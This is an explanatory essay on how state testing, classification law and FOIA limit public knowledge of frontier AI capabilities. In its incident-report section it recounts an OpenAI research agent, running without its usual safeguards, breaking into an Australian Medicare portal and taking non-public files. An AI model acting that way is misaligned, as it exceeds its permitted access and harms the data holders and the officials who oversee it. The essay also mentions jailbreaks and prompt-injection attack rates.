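# How state interest and classified channels affect public disclosure of frontier AI capabilities

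## Who learns what a frontier model can do

Companies that build advanced AI models test them before release, and governments now test some of them too. The tests check such things as whether a model can break into a computer network or help someone make a biological weapon. Some results appear in public documents, while others stay inside the company, a government office, or a few organisations that receive the model early. "The public" here means everyone without special access, including voters, customers and journalists but also criminals and foreign intelligence services. Much of the difficulty with disclosure is that publishing a result for voters also makes it available to spies.

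A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The same model can write software, summarise contracts and answer questions about chemistry, so its makers do not know in advance everything it will do well. The set of frontier models changes within months. In December 2026, the safety company Gray Swan compared leading models including OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*.

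### Tests, safeguards and system cards

A *capability evaluation* is a test of what a model can do. Evaluators give the model tasks, often with tools such as a web browser or a command line, and grade the outcome. In a cyber evaluation, the task might be to find a flaw in a program and write code that exploits it. The result is called a *capability finding*. A success shows that the model can do the task, but a failure may only mean that the evaluators gave it poor instructions, weak tools or too few attempts. A finding therefore usually establishes a minimum for the model's ability but gives little information about its maximum.

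*Safeguards* are measures that stop users from reaching a capability. They include training the model to refuse certain requests, filtering out dangerous answers, and limiting who can have an account. They leave the underlying ability in place, so what a model can do is scored separately from what a customer can get it to do. The gap between the two can shrink, because Gray Swan found that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weaken when an attacker persists.

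For this reason, a *pre-release evaluation*, a test of a model before its public release, often uses a version with the safeguards reduced or removed. Developers frequently supply such versions to CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, a May 5, 2026 notice from CAISI's parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). By that date, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on advanced models that the public had never used.

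The public usually gets a *system card*, the developer's own published report on a model's capabilities, risks and safeguards. The developer decides what to include, subject to legal requirements. Gray Swan and other outside groups also check models, but most public data on model safety still comes from developers' own testing, as iAfrica noted.

### The agencies

CAISI began as the US AI Safety Institute. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced its new name, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, on June 3, 2025 (Carvao, 2025). By November 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. The last change followed President Trump's decision to call artificial intelligence "super intelligence". Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* dates that decision to September 2026.

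The centre makes voluntary agreements with developers. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page, its mandate is to lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, with a focus on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. But the agreements of May 2026 also support testing in classified environments, and evaluators from other parts of the government may take part. The Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reports that the centre is allocated $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget.

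That counterpart is the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which tests frontier models and publishes some of its results. NIST lists a pre-deployment evaluation that the two institutes ran jointly when both still had "Safety" in their names.

Under *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order of June 2, 2026 printed in the Federal Register, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which AI models count as *covered frontier models*, those whose cyber capabilities pass a classified threshold. The NSA intercepts foreign communications and helps protect the US government's most sensitive networks. Its director consults the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House office that coordinates cybersecurity policy, on those decisions. Sean Cairncross ran that office and carried out the June order until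 November 2026, when officials named Kirsten Davies of the Defense Department to succeed him, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages*.

### Five audiences and five layers

Five audiences can learn of a capability finding: *the developer's staff*, *government evaluators*, *trusted partners*, *cleared overseers* and *the public*. The developer's staff usually learn first. Government evaluators at CAISI, the NSA or UK AISI work directly with the model. Trusted partners are organisations, such as critical infrastructure operators, that receive a covered frontier model before its wider release so that they can strengthen their defences. Cleared overseers are people outside the testing agencies, mainly on congressional committees, who are allowed to see secret material so that they can supervise those agencies.

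It would be too simple to ask whether an audience "knows" about a finding, because a finding comes apart into layers, and people can pass on one layer without the others:

- **Existence:** the bare fact that the model has the capability.
- **Score:** how well it did, for instance 26 tasks out of 40.
- **Tasks:** the actual problems, with their instructions and correct answers.
- **Method:** the tools, the number of attempts, the computing budget, the state of the safeguards and the way the evaluators graded the work.
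- **Product:** anything concrete that the model made or found during the test, such as an unknown software flaw or a working piece of attack code.

A score can mislead readers who don't know how it was measured. Gray Swan reported that attackers who hid malicious instructions in the material a model was reading succeeded against Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time within 15 attacks. An attacker with 1,500 tries might succeed much more often. Grading matters as much as the number of tries. Sayash Kapoor, who researches the evaluation of AI agents (models that carry out long chains of actions by themselves), gave the Associated Press the example of an agent that books a flight. Evaluators who look only at the final booking may record a success even though the agent made a serious mistake on the way, which they would notice only by reading through all the steps.

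Tasks and products are sensitive for different reasons. If evaluators publish their tasks, the tasks can end up in the training data of later models, and the test no longer measures what those models can do. Evaluators would have this reason to withhold tasks even without state secrecy. A product is useful to an attacker who has no access to the model. But a software flaw loses most of its value to attackers once the software's maker has fixed it and users have installed the fix.

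### One test result, followed outward

Suppose a developer finishes a model, M, and its security team tests whether M can break into forty programs, each with a flaw the team already knows about. With the safeguards off, M succeeds on 14 of the 40 at the first attempt, and on 26 when the team allows ten attempts per program. With the safeguards that customers will face, it succeeds on 2. During the tests, M also finds a flaw the team did not know about in a file-transfer program that many hospitals use.

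Within the company, only the security team knows every layer of information. A salesperson may know only that M is "strong at cyber", and a sensible company would tell very few employees about the hospital flaw.

The developer then gives CAISI and the NSA access to M with the safeguards off. It shares the score, a summary of the method and the hospital flaw, but not the forty tasks. The NSA does not need them because it has its own classified set of 25 tasks, of which M completes 17. Under the June order, officials share such assessments with developers "as appropriate". In this case they tell the developer only that M counts as a covered frontier model, so it does not learn which of the classified tasks M completed.

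A hospital network is among the trusted partners. Its engineers discover what M can do by using it, and they learn of the file-transfer flaw because they have to protect themselves against it, but nobody gives them the score. A congressional committee hears both scores and an outline of the hospital problem in a closed briefing. It does not hear about the ten attempts, because no official mentions them and no member thinks to ask. Such oversight depends heavily on knowing what to ask for. The Associated Press reported that members of Congress began asking in August 2026 why CAISI had stopped making its reports public.

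Finally, M goes on sale with a system card that includes the scores of 26 out of 40 and 2 out of 40 but omits the number of attempts. A reader sees a 65% success rate and cannot tell that it was 35% with a single attempt. Some weeks later, the maker of the file-transfer program releases a patch, which makes the flaw public, quite possibly with no mention of M.

For the developer's own finding, the distribution looks like this:

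| Audience | Existence | Score | Tasks | Method | Product (the hospital flaw) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's security team | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Government evaluators | Yes | Yes | No | Summary | Yes |
| Trusted partner, before release | Yes, from use | No | No | No | Yes |
| Congressional committee | Yes | Yes | No | No | Outline |
| Public | Yes | Yes | No | No | After the repair |

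Each audience learns different things, so the audiences can't be ranked from most to least informed. The hospital engineers have the most dangerous information but lack a number later published in the system card. The committee has more authority than the engineers but knows less about the flaw.

In September 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the company had submitted its Astra model for government review and called the process "productive". The public learned that a review had happened but not what it found. Neither the companies nor the administration had to disclose even that much, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The results of a model's work can also affect people well before anyone explains them. The Hindustan Times article on Cairncross's departure describes a string of outages at banks, airlines and federal agencies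 that resulted from repairs to flaws AI had identified. Democrats in Congress complained that the administration was slow to explain the outages.

### Classification levels and records requests

In the United States, *classified information* is information that an authorised official has formally marked because its disclosure could damage national security. The rules are in Executive Order 13526, which the Information Security Oversight Office's *Classified National Security Information* (2009) prints in full. The three levels differ only in the harm that an official could reasonably expect from unauthorised disclosure: damage to the national security for *Confidential*, serious damage for *Secret*, and exceptionally grave damage for *Top Secret*. At every level the official must be able to identify or describe the damage. An official in significant doubt about whether to classify something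 should leave it unclassified, and one in doubt about the level should choose the lower. The name of the lowest level causes confusion, because in ordinary speech "confidential" just means unpublished. CBS News called the government's framework for testing models confidential without reporting that it carried any classification marking, and plenty of material is *confidential but unclassified* because a contract, a statute or an official's choice keeps it from the public.

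Under the same order, a person may see classified information only if an agency has found them eligible, they have signed a nondisclosure agreement, and they need the information for their work. An engineer with a Top Secret clearance who works on submarines is not entitled to see the NSA's results for M, because that work does not require them.

For everyone else the main legal tool is the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which gives any person of any nationality a right to request federal agency records. According to the Department of Justice's *Freedom of Information Act Basics for New Federal Employees*, the requester writes to the agency, which reviews the request, searches for the records, checks them for exempt material and releases the rest. Of the nine exemptions, the first listed in Public Records Path's *How to File a Federal FOIA Request* covers classified national security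 information. The agency should also consider whether release would cause foreseeable harm, a standard Congress added to the act in 2016. It then sends what FOIA Wiki's *FOIA Basics* calls a determination letter, which explains whether it will release all, some or none of the records, and why. The normal limit for that decision is 20 working days, though requests often take months or years. A requester who is refused can appeal within the agency and then sue in federal court. FOIA does not cover Congress, the courts or the president's immediate staff, and it gives no right to files that a developer keeps on its own premises. If the existence of a record is itself classified, the agency may decline to confirm or deny that it has one, so a request about M might not even establish that the NSA had tested it.

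How much any outsider learned about M's result therefore depended on what officials had found out, the rules that covered each layer, and what the developer chose to hand over or publish. The same is true of real models, which raises three questions. What does the state know about frontier models that the public does not? What keeps that knowledge secret? And how does the state affect what developers disclose, through contracts, market access, clearances and the threat of penalties?

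## What governments can find out that the public cannot

*Government-held capability knowledge* is anything officials know about what a model can do that the public does not. The developer may know it too. In the invented case of model M, this knowledge included the NSA's result of 17 tasks out of 25 and, until the repair, the hospital flaw. Officials get it in four main ways: they test models with the safeguards off, judge models' answers against secret information about weapons, use models on secret networks, and receive reports when a model has done something it should not have.

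### Models with the safeguards off

On May 5, 2026, CAISI announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Together with its existing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, these gave the US government early access to models from five major developers, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*. Companies take part voluntarily. According to NIST, the new agreements also cover research and further tests after release, and CAISI had renegotiated its existing partnerships to match the commerce secretary's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan.

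NIST reported more than 40 completed evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, without naming the models or giving the results. Readers can't tell whether it evaluated 40 models or a handful of models many times. Public information about classified testing is also imprecise. Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* reports that the tests will take place in classified environments, while NIST says only that the agreements "support" such testing.

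Other agencies take part through the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) taskforce, which the centre set up in November 2024 and chairs. The founding members were the Defense Department (including the NSA), the Energy Department with ten of its national laboratories, the Department of Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. More than ten agencies had joined by May 2026. They jointly develop test methods, assess risks and carry out *red-teaming*, in which experts attack a system to find out how it fails. This lets a weapons scientist at a national laboratory help test a model that only CAISI could have obtained from the developer.

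How much this access helps depends on the model. Anyone can download an *open-weight* model, one whose developer publishes the trained model, and remove its safeguards. CAISI assessed one of these, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai, so the government had no access that the public lacked. With a closed model, outsiders have to get past the safeguards through prompting. If they fail, they don't know whether the model lacks the skill or the safeguards worked. Government testers who have the safeguards turned off have much less of this problem, although they can still underestimate a model for the other reasons that make a failed test hard to interpret.

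### Secret knowledge of weapons

A tester who asks a model how to build a nuclear weapon needs to know whether the answer is right. Very few people can tell, and most of them are not free to discuss it. The government can check the answer against knowledge that the developer lacks.

The best-documented example is Anthropic's work with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that looks after US nuclear weapons. In April 2024 NNSA staff began red-teaming Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's main models, to see whether it gave away dangerous information, and they later tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet. According to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024), Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a top secret environment, a claim outsiders would struggle to check. Anthropic did not disclose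 the findings, citing their sensitivity, but planned to share them with scientific laboratories and other organisations.

After a year of this testing, the NNSA gave Anthropic a list of indicators that separate worrying conversations about nuclear weapons from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy. The agency wrote the list at a classification level it could share with the company's team. According to its own account of the project, Anthropic turned the list into a *classifier*, a program that labels conversations automatically. Because the NNSA could not share its secrets and Anthropic did not want to share its users' conversations, they tested the classifier on artificial prompts, more than 300 of them according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*.

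The classifier caught 94.8% of the worrying prompts and raised no false alarms, for an overall accuracy of 96.2%. About 73% of the prompts must have been worrying, because the 5.2% of worrying prompts it missed account for all the errors, which were 3.8% of the total. That leaves only about 80 harmless prompts. A classifier that wrongly flags 1% of harmless conversations would have about a 45% chance of flagging none of the 80. In real use, the classifier wrongly flagged conversations about news from the Middle East, which a second system then identified as harmless.

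The public knows a good deal about the filter, but the published figures don't show how much Claude itself could help someone design a weapon, a capability finding that the NNSA could have made. The agency was willing to share only part of its criteria, even with Anthropic.

### Use on classified networks

Officials can also learn about a model by using it. Anthropic, with Palantir and Amazon Web Services, began offering Claude to US intelligence agencies in November 2024, according to Axios. On May 1, 2026, the Pentagon announced agreements with Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA, OpenAI, SpaceX and Reflection to run AI on its classified networks, and it added Oracle a few hours later, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026). The agreements cover networks at Impact Levels 6 and 7, the Pentagon's tiers for classified computing.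 Washington Technology's *Pentagon makes agreements with 7 companies to add AI to classified networks* (2026) lists combining data from many sources among the intended uses, and DW quoted the Pentagon as referring to "lawful operational use". Officials did not say which models would run there first or when, according to WinBuzzer's *Pentagon Clears 8 AI Firms for Classified IL6/IL7 Networks* (2026).

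If an analyst asks a model to summarise 200 intercepted messages and later discovers that it misread three of them, she learns something about its reliability that no public test shows, because the public has neither the messages nor the correct reading of them. But the wider government learns of the errors only if she writes them down and somebody collects such notes, and the developer may never hear of them.

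Pozniak and Sania (2026), of Harvard's Belfer Center, argue in *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap* that governments and AI companies both have weak incentives to disclose how models perform in diplomatic and security work. These operations are sensitive, and states have strategic reasons to hide their tasks, data, models and evaluation standards. States also dislike admitting errors. Commercial and contractual pressures discourage developers from revealing failures or the conditions under which a secret customer uses their model. If they are right about both, neither side will volunteer the information, and the public will see least of the uses with the highest stakes. They add that secrecy makes it hard to tell how many agencies and allies rely on the same few models and could therefore all suffer the same failure at once.

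The premises are plausible, and the Pentagon's reluctance to say which models it would use fits the first. I expect exceptions to the second, since a developer that wins a government's trust has reason to advertise its successes. Public information would then make secret use look more successful than it is, which is arguably worse than having no information. However, Pozniak and Sania reason from incentives and offer no internal records or interviews to show how any particular decision was made.

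Pozniak and Sania screened the titles and abstracts (in some cases only the titles) of 79,954 records from 2018 to April 2026 and found just 12 papers that evaluate AI on foreign-policy tasks or close substitutes. Outsiders therefore have little published evidence to go on. We can't infer from this how much governments know, because the literature would have the same gap whether they tested their models thoroughly in secret or hardly at all. Pozniak and Sania suspect that governments have limited ability to examine the systems they use, so secret use might leave both the public and the state uninformed about what those systems can do.

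### Incident reports

Developers can also tell the government when something goes wrong. In October 2026 the leaders of the Super Intelligence Force, President Trump's AI task force, warned companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification". One of them, the defence undersecretary Emil Michael, was to build a system for developers to give the government early warning of hacks, breaches and *jailbreaks* (prompts that defeat a model's safeguards), according to *Trump's AI task force starts work* (Stan, 2026). The force did not discuss new laws or rules at its first official meeting.

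A case in Australia illustrates what happens without a working system. In June 2026 OpenAI had an internal agent, without the usual safeguards of its public models, research medical spending. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from one Australian health agency. It then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public files. Documents tabled in the Australian parliament in November allow a fairly exact reconstruction, which Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* sets out:

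| Date (2026, Australian time) | What happened | Days since the break-in |
|---|---|---|
| June 19 | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| By August 12 | OpenAI's security team records the incident | 54 |
| September 10 | OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs Medicare | 83 |
| September 11 | The agency's security staff notice the email | 84 |
| September 15 | They confirm the flaw, inform the country's signals intelligence agency and take the portal offline | 88 |
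| September 19 | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learn of it | 92 |

OpenAI sent its email to an inbox for security tips from the public. The company said it had found no evidence that the agent reached patient records, and officials rated the impact low. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese still complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

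The government of the country whose website the agent broke into learned of the break-in twelve weeks later, and only because OpenAI wrote to it. For most of that time OpenAI did not know either, or at least had not recorded it. The evidence was on OpenAI's computers from the first day, but nobody looked at it until the company reviewed billions of past test and training runs.

Once officials knew, they wanted to control the news. The information security chief at Services Australia told the minister's office that he would seek OpenAI's agreement to publish nothing without mutual consent. For a short time, officials and the company knew that an OpenAI agent could break into a government server unprompted, while the public did not.

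### How far ahead is the state?

I think there is little evidence that the government knows far more about frontier models than anybody outside, despite all this secret testing.

CAISI is a small organisation. Its budget of $10 million a year has not grown since fiscal 2024, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts the budget at about $15 million because it includes half of a two-year loan from a government technology fund. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, uses the same figure. According to Transformer, UK AISI has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff. The Associated Press, which leaves out the loan, gave a funding ratio of eight to one. Both ratios imply a British budget of between $80 million and $90 million a year.

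Representative Jay Obernolte, who sponsors a bill to establish CAISI in law, thinks the centre needs closer to $100 million. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* estimates $67–155 million a year for an enlarged centre, plus setup costs. Funding matters because the people who can test frontier models can earn much more by building them. Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, gave Congress the same explanation for why hiring is hard. CAISI does have some very good people, including Paul Christiano, who used to lead work at OpenAI on making models behave as intended.

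CAISI's budget is only part of what the US government spends on testing AI, since the members of TRAINS contribute their own staff and equipment. The NSA could also have a large programme that does not appear in these figures. Transformer notes that the system cards for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and for Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models list several weaknesses that UK AISI found, and none from CAISI. CAISI might have found nothing worth listing, or its findings might have stayed secret, and the system cards don't show which.

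What an agency's testers learn may not reach the officials who make decisions. In 2026 the administration imposed export controls on Mythos and Fable, and Anthropic's models went offline. CAISI appears to have tested the model days earlier, and its director was reportedly briefed on what the model could do. Transformer nonetheless found that the tests had little influence on the outcome, which depended more on a contest among the president's advisers.

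A column in Semafor takes the sceptical view further. Critics had objected to the White House's plan to keep secret the framework under which developers submit their strongest models 30 days before release. The columnist answered that officials did not yet have much to hide. Nobody fully understands how these models work, he argued, and more of the existing knowledge about AI safety is in private hands. On this view, the main benefit to the government is a head start, particularly on cyber attack and defence.

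The column gives no evidence about what the NSA or the NNSA hold, so it can't settle whether classified benchmarks let the government learn things the public can't. It is more convincing about the models themselves, though the head start it describes is limited. If a developer hands over a model 30 days before putting it on sale, the government's lead is about 30 days for anything customers can discover by using it. The lead lasts longer for skills that the safeguards hide and for models that the developer never releases.

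### When secret knowledge ran years ahead

Governments have been much further ahead than that in other fields. Cryptography, the science of secret writing, has two well-documented cases.

Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages had to share a secret key first. James Ellis, who worked at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, realised that this was unnecessary if the recipient took part in the encoding. He proved in 1970 that it was possible in principle, using look-up tables far too large to build. Cocks (1973), in *A Note on 'Non-Secret Encryption'*, found a practical method. The recipient chooses two large prime numbers, P and Q, and openly sends their product, N. The sender turns a message, written as a number M, into

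$$C = M^N \bmod N,$$

the remainder after dividing $M^N$ by N.

For example, if P is 3 and Q is 5, then N is 15. The message 2 becomes 8, because $2^{15}$ is 32,768, which leaves a remainder of 8 when divided by 15. To recover the message, the recipient uses two powers, 3 and 1, which come from a short calculation with P and Q. Dividing $8^3$ by 5 leaves 2, and dividing $8^1$ by 3 also leaves 2. The only number below 15 that leaves 2 in both cases is 2, so that is the message. An eavesdropper who sees only N and C has to find P and Q first, which is easy when N is 15 but was, as far as anyone knew, impractically slow when N is hundreds of digits long.

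This is essentially the RSA algorithm, which three researchers at MIT described in April 1977, about three and a half years after Cocks. The Americans Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman had published the general idea in 1976, six years after Ellis's proof. GCHQ acknowledged its work only in December 1997. GCHQ benefits from the claim, but Schneier writes in *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption* that experts believe it. Ellis explains the delay in *The history of Non-Secret Encryption* by saying that most scientists want to publish first, whereas cryptographers get the most value from their work when opponents know as little as possible. Agencies reveal such secrets for the historical record, once further secrecy has no benefit.

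The insiders were poor judges of how long their lead would last. In July 1976 Ellis wrote in a classified paper that Diffie and Hellman had little idea how to make their scheme work, and a month later they had made it work. *Non-Secret Encryption*, Bomgardner's history from the NSA's own historical centre, reports that by October an NSA official had recorded that the method was no longer secret. GCHQ still kept quiet for another 21 years. Ellis also concedes that nobody inside GCHQ had anticipated another public scheme of the period, based on the "knapsack problem", though it turned out to be weak.

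The second case concerns the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a cipher that IBM designed with advice from the NSA and that became a US standard in 1977. The government published the cipher in full but not the reasoning behind it, and many people suspected a hidden weakness. Coppersmith (1994), in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks*, revealed that IBM had designed the cipher to resist a powerful attack now called *differential cryptanalysis*. IBM's team knew of the attack by 1974, but outsiders did not describe it in print until about 1990.

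The attacker has the target machine encrypt two messages that differ in a known way. DES combines each message with the secret key in a way that cancels out when the attacker compares the two, so he can follow the difference between them without knowing the key. He loses track only at eight small look-up tables, the S-boxes, where one input difference can produce several possible output differences. If some of these are much more likely than others, he can guess which one occurred and eventually work out the key. IBM's designers chose the tables so that no guess would be right more than a quarter of the time at any S-box where the messages differed. If the messages differ at n S-boxes along the way, his chance of guessing right at all of them is at most about $(1/4)^n$. As a result, the best public attack needed about $1.6 \times 10^{14}$ chosen messages, which Coppersmith considers too many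 to be practical.

Coppersmith helped to design DES and admits to strong opinions about it, but outsiders could check the strength of its S-boxes (substitution tables) for themselves. An encyclopedia article in the SolarSPELL digital library quotes an account in which the NSA helped to strengthen the S-boxes but also pressed IBM to shorten the key from 64 bits to 48. That would have made it easier to try every possible key, and the NSA and IBM settled on 56 bits.

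### Companies usually know first

These histories show that a lead of three to sixteen years is possible, and that an agency can keep its role secret long after the lead has ended. They are a poor guide to the size of any lead in AI. Ellis and Cocks worked for the government, which could lock away the few pages that described their discovery. A frontier model comes from a company, whose engineers can test it while it is still in training, and CAISI sees it when the company hands it over. If the model goes on sale, customers also start to discover its abilities, and a rival with similar methods may soon build a comparable one.

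In AI, governments come closest to GCHQ's position when judging whether a model's answer would really help someone build a weapon. The NNSA's knowledge of bomb design did not come from any AI company, and customers will not reproduce it by using Claude, however many of them there are. On this narrow question, the state could well be years ahead of everyone else. On most other questions about a model, its officials depend on what the developer has noticed and decided to pass on.

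DES is the better precedent for that situation, because a private company also knew the secret. IBM's researchers knew of the attack but published nothing about it for two decades, out of concern that publishing would harm national security and make the United States lose its advantage over other countries. Coppersmith writes that, after discussions with the NSA, "it was decided" to withhold the design reasoning. His wording does not specify whether the agency ordered the silence, asked for it or merely agreed.

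## When a private company's AI findings can be classified

Coppersmith's account does not settle whether the NSA could have ordered IBM to keep quiet about DES. An AI developer would face the same question if its engineers found that a new model could shut down power stations and an official told them not to publish. Under the general rules in the United States, the government can classify such a finding only if disclosure would be dangerous and the government has some claim to the information, such as having produced or paid for it. Two older statutes, one on nuclear energy and one on patents, do not require such a claim.

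### Four conditions

The Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) sets the general rules for classification. It was still in force in August 2026, when the director of the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), which supervises the classification system, reformed its appeals procedure. ISOO's *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026) cites the order as the source of the rules for all three levels of secrecy. An official may classify information for the first time only if it meets four conditions, which concern the official, the government's claim to the information, its subject and the damage disclosure could cause.

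The official must hold *original classification authority*, the power to classify information for the first time. The president, the vice president, agency heads and other officials whom the president designates have this power, and they can delegate it in writing. An Air Force notice of August 2026 put the number of holders in the hundreds, according to ExecutiveGov's *Steve Feinberg Issues DOW Memo on AI Classification Pilot*. A developer's employees do not have it. A government contractor who creates information that seems to need classifying must protect it and send it to the relevant agency, which has 30 days to decide.

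The government has a claim to information that it owns, produced, had someone else produce, or controls. Ownership and production are fairly easy to recognise, but control is harder because the order does not define it. The order treats the terms of the contract as decisive for a contractor's records, which suggests that the wording of a testing agreement could matter a great deal to an AI developer.

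The information must also concern one of eight subjects, including military plans and foreign relations. Three of them easily cover AI findings: scientific and technological matters relating to national security, the vulnerabilities or capabilities of systems and infrastructure, and the development or use of weapons of mass destruction. Few findings that worry a security official would fall outside the eight subjects.

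Finally, the official must be able to describe the damage that disclosure would do. This is easy for the NSA's 25 secret tasks in the model M example, since foreign intelligence services could learn from them which kinds of flaw the agency knows how to exploit. It is harder for the bare fact that M is good at hacking, particularly if customers will soon discover it. An agency can classify the tasks and leave the bare fact open, because it has to mark which portions of a document are secret. It can also classify a *compilation*, a collection of unclassified items that together reveal something new. For example, a list of programs that M can break into might be harmless until an analyst adds the names of the water companies that use each one.

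Officials may not classify information to hide lawbreaking or mistakes, to spare an organisation embarrassment, or to restrain competition, so they cannot lawfully classify a poor safety score just because it would hurt a developer's sales. They also may not classify basic research with no clear link to national security. But the order gives companies no rights they can enforce in court. People with authorised access can challenge a marking, and members of the public can request a declassification review, with a final appeal to a panel of senior officials. According to ISOO, that panel had more than 1,200 appeals waiting in August 2026, more than half of them because an agency had missed a deadline. If an official cannot set an earlier date, information normally stays secret for 10 years, or up to 25 if the official thinks it sensitive enough, by which time any model it describes will be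 obsolete.

### How secrecy passes from one document to another

A document can also become secret without a new decision by anyone with original authority. *Derivative classification* happens when someone paraphrases, restates or incorporates classified information, or generates it in a new form. That person has to carry over the old markings. If a CAISI analyst summarises an NSA report that stays secret until 2031 and an NNSA list that stays secret until 2036, her summary stays secret until 2036. Any paragraph she adds about M's published system card remains unclassified.

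Officials can also decide in advance what to classify by writing a *classification guide*, which lists the elements of a subject that must be classified, with the level and duration for each. If a guide lists success rates for attacks on power-station software, a government tester who later measures a new rate must mark it as classified, even though no senior official has reviewed it.

Derivative classification, however, requires a classified source. If an engineer's own experiments show something that also appears in a secret report she has never seen, she has not restated the report, and nothing in the order's definition makes her finding secret. This matters a great deal when a developer and a government agency test the same model.

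### Four tests of one model

The simplest case is the developer's own test of M on its own forty tasks. The subject is one that can be classified, and an official could probably describe some damage from disclosure, but the government has no claim to the result, so the developer may publish it. If the Pentagon had paid for the test, the developer would have produced the result for the government, and an official could classify it.

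The law is less clear once the developer sends its results to CAISI. The agency's copy is arguably under government control, so an authorised official could classify it. *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing* (Pistillo and Stix, 2024) proposed a system that could make this common. Developers would report early signs of dangerous capabilities to AI safety institutes, which would classify the reports if necessary or mark them as "controlled". Such a marking would bind officials and anyone who got the information from them. It would be strange if it also silenced the developer, which had the result before the government did, but "control" is undefined, so an agency has some room to argue that it does.

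Suppose instead that the NSA lends its 25 classified tasks to a few of the developer's engineers who hold clearances, and M solves 17. The developer may not publish the tasks or the transcripts of M's attempts, which are also secret because they restate the tasks. The score of 17 out of 25 repeats none of the tasks' content. But a classification guide could also cover scores, on the ground that they help outsiders work out where the classified threshold for a covered frontier model lies. If no guide or other decision covers scores, the developer has a good argument for publishing the score.

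The developer can go on publishing M's score on its own forty tasks, but its engineers will have signed nondisclosure agreements that may require them to submit their writing for review. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court enforced such an agreement against a former CIA officer, even though the government conceded, for the purposes of that case, that his book revealed no classified information. It is uncertain how the rules would apply if engineers who had seen the NSA's tasks wrote a similar public test.

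When the NSA itself tests a developer's model, the government has produced the result, so an official can classify it if disclosure would damage national security. A developer that receives the classified report may not publish or paraphrase it. The developer may still publish its own tests of the model, even if they reveal the same ability, since otherwise the government could stop a company from discussing its own model by testing it once.

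Sometimes it will be hard to tell who discovered a result. Suppose the NSA tells the developer in a secret briefing that M is unusually good at attacking satellite links. The developer then writes its own satellite tasks and confirms this. The experiment is new, but the developer knew where to look only because of the briefing, so an agency could call the result a restatement of what officials had said. The developer would have a stronger case if people who did not attend the briefing had chosen the tasks. A similar dispute could arise over records. If the NSA's testers use M over a connection to the developer's servers, the developer may have a log of every question they asked. Those questions would still be government information, and the testing agreement would have to settle who keeps the log.

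A model trained on classified data is the hardest case, because the order dates from 2009 and has no provision for it. Suppose the Pentagon has M trained further on 10,000 classified reports. Training changes M's *weights*, the billions of numbers that determine its answers. The order counts recorded information in any medium as a document, which would include a file of weights, and a user might be able to extract passages of the reports from it. An agency would therefore probably treat the file as a derivative of the reports. Nobody can say which numbers hold which report, so the agency could not mark the classified portions separately and would have to classify the whole file at the level of the most highly classified report.

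The developer could not safely release this version of M, but it might be able to publish some scores. M's score on school mathematics problems reveals nothing from the reports. A high score on naming the locations of secret radar stations would show that the reports contain those locations. It is not settled whether a model still counts as secret if determined testers cannot extract any secrets from it, or whether its answers on unrelated subjects need markings.

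### Information that is secret from birth

The Atomic Energy Act, which Congress passed in 1946 and revised in 1954, takes precedence over the executive order. The act created a category called *Restricted Data*, which covers all data on the design, manufacture or use of nuclear weapons, on the production of materials such as plutonium and enriched uranium, and on the use of those materials to generate energy, unless the government has declassified the data. Lawyers call this information "born secret" because it is secret from the moment someone creates it, even at a university or a private company, without an official having to classify it (Mark and Scher, *Governing AI R&D*, 2025). It is a crime to share Restricted Data with intent to injure the United States or to give a foreign nation an advantage.

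This could affect whether a developer's findings from testing its own model are classified. If M gave the developer's safety team a workable new design for part of a nuclear bomb, that design would immediately be Restricted Data, even if no official had seen it and the company owned everything involved. The team might not recognise the design's significance without the NNSA's help, so developers have good reason to involve the agency early, as Anthropic did.

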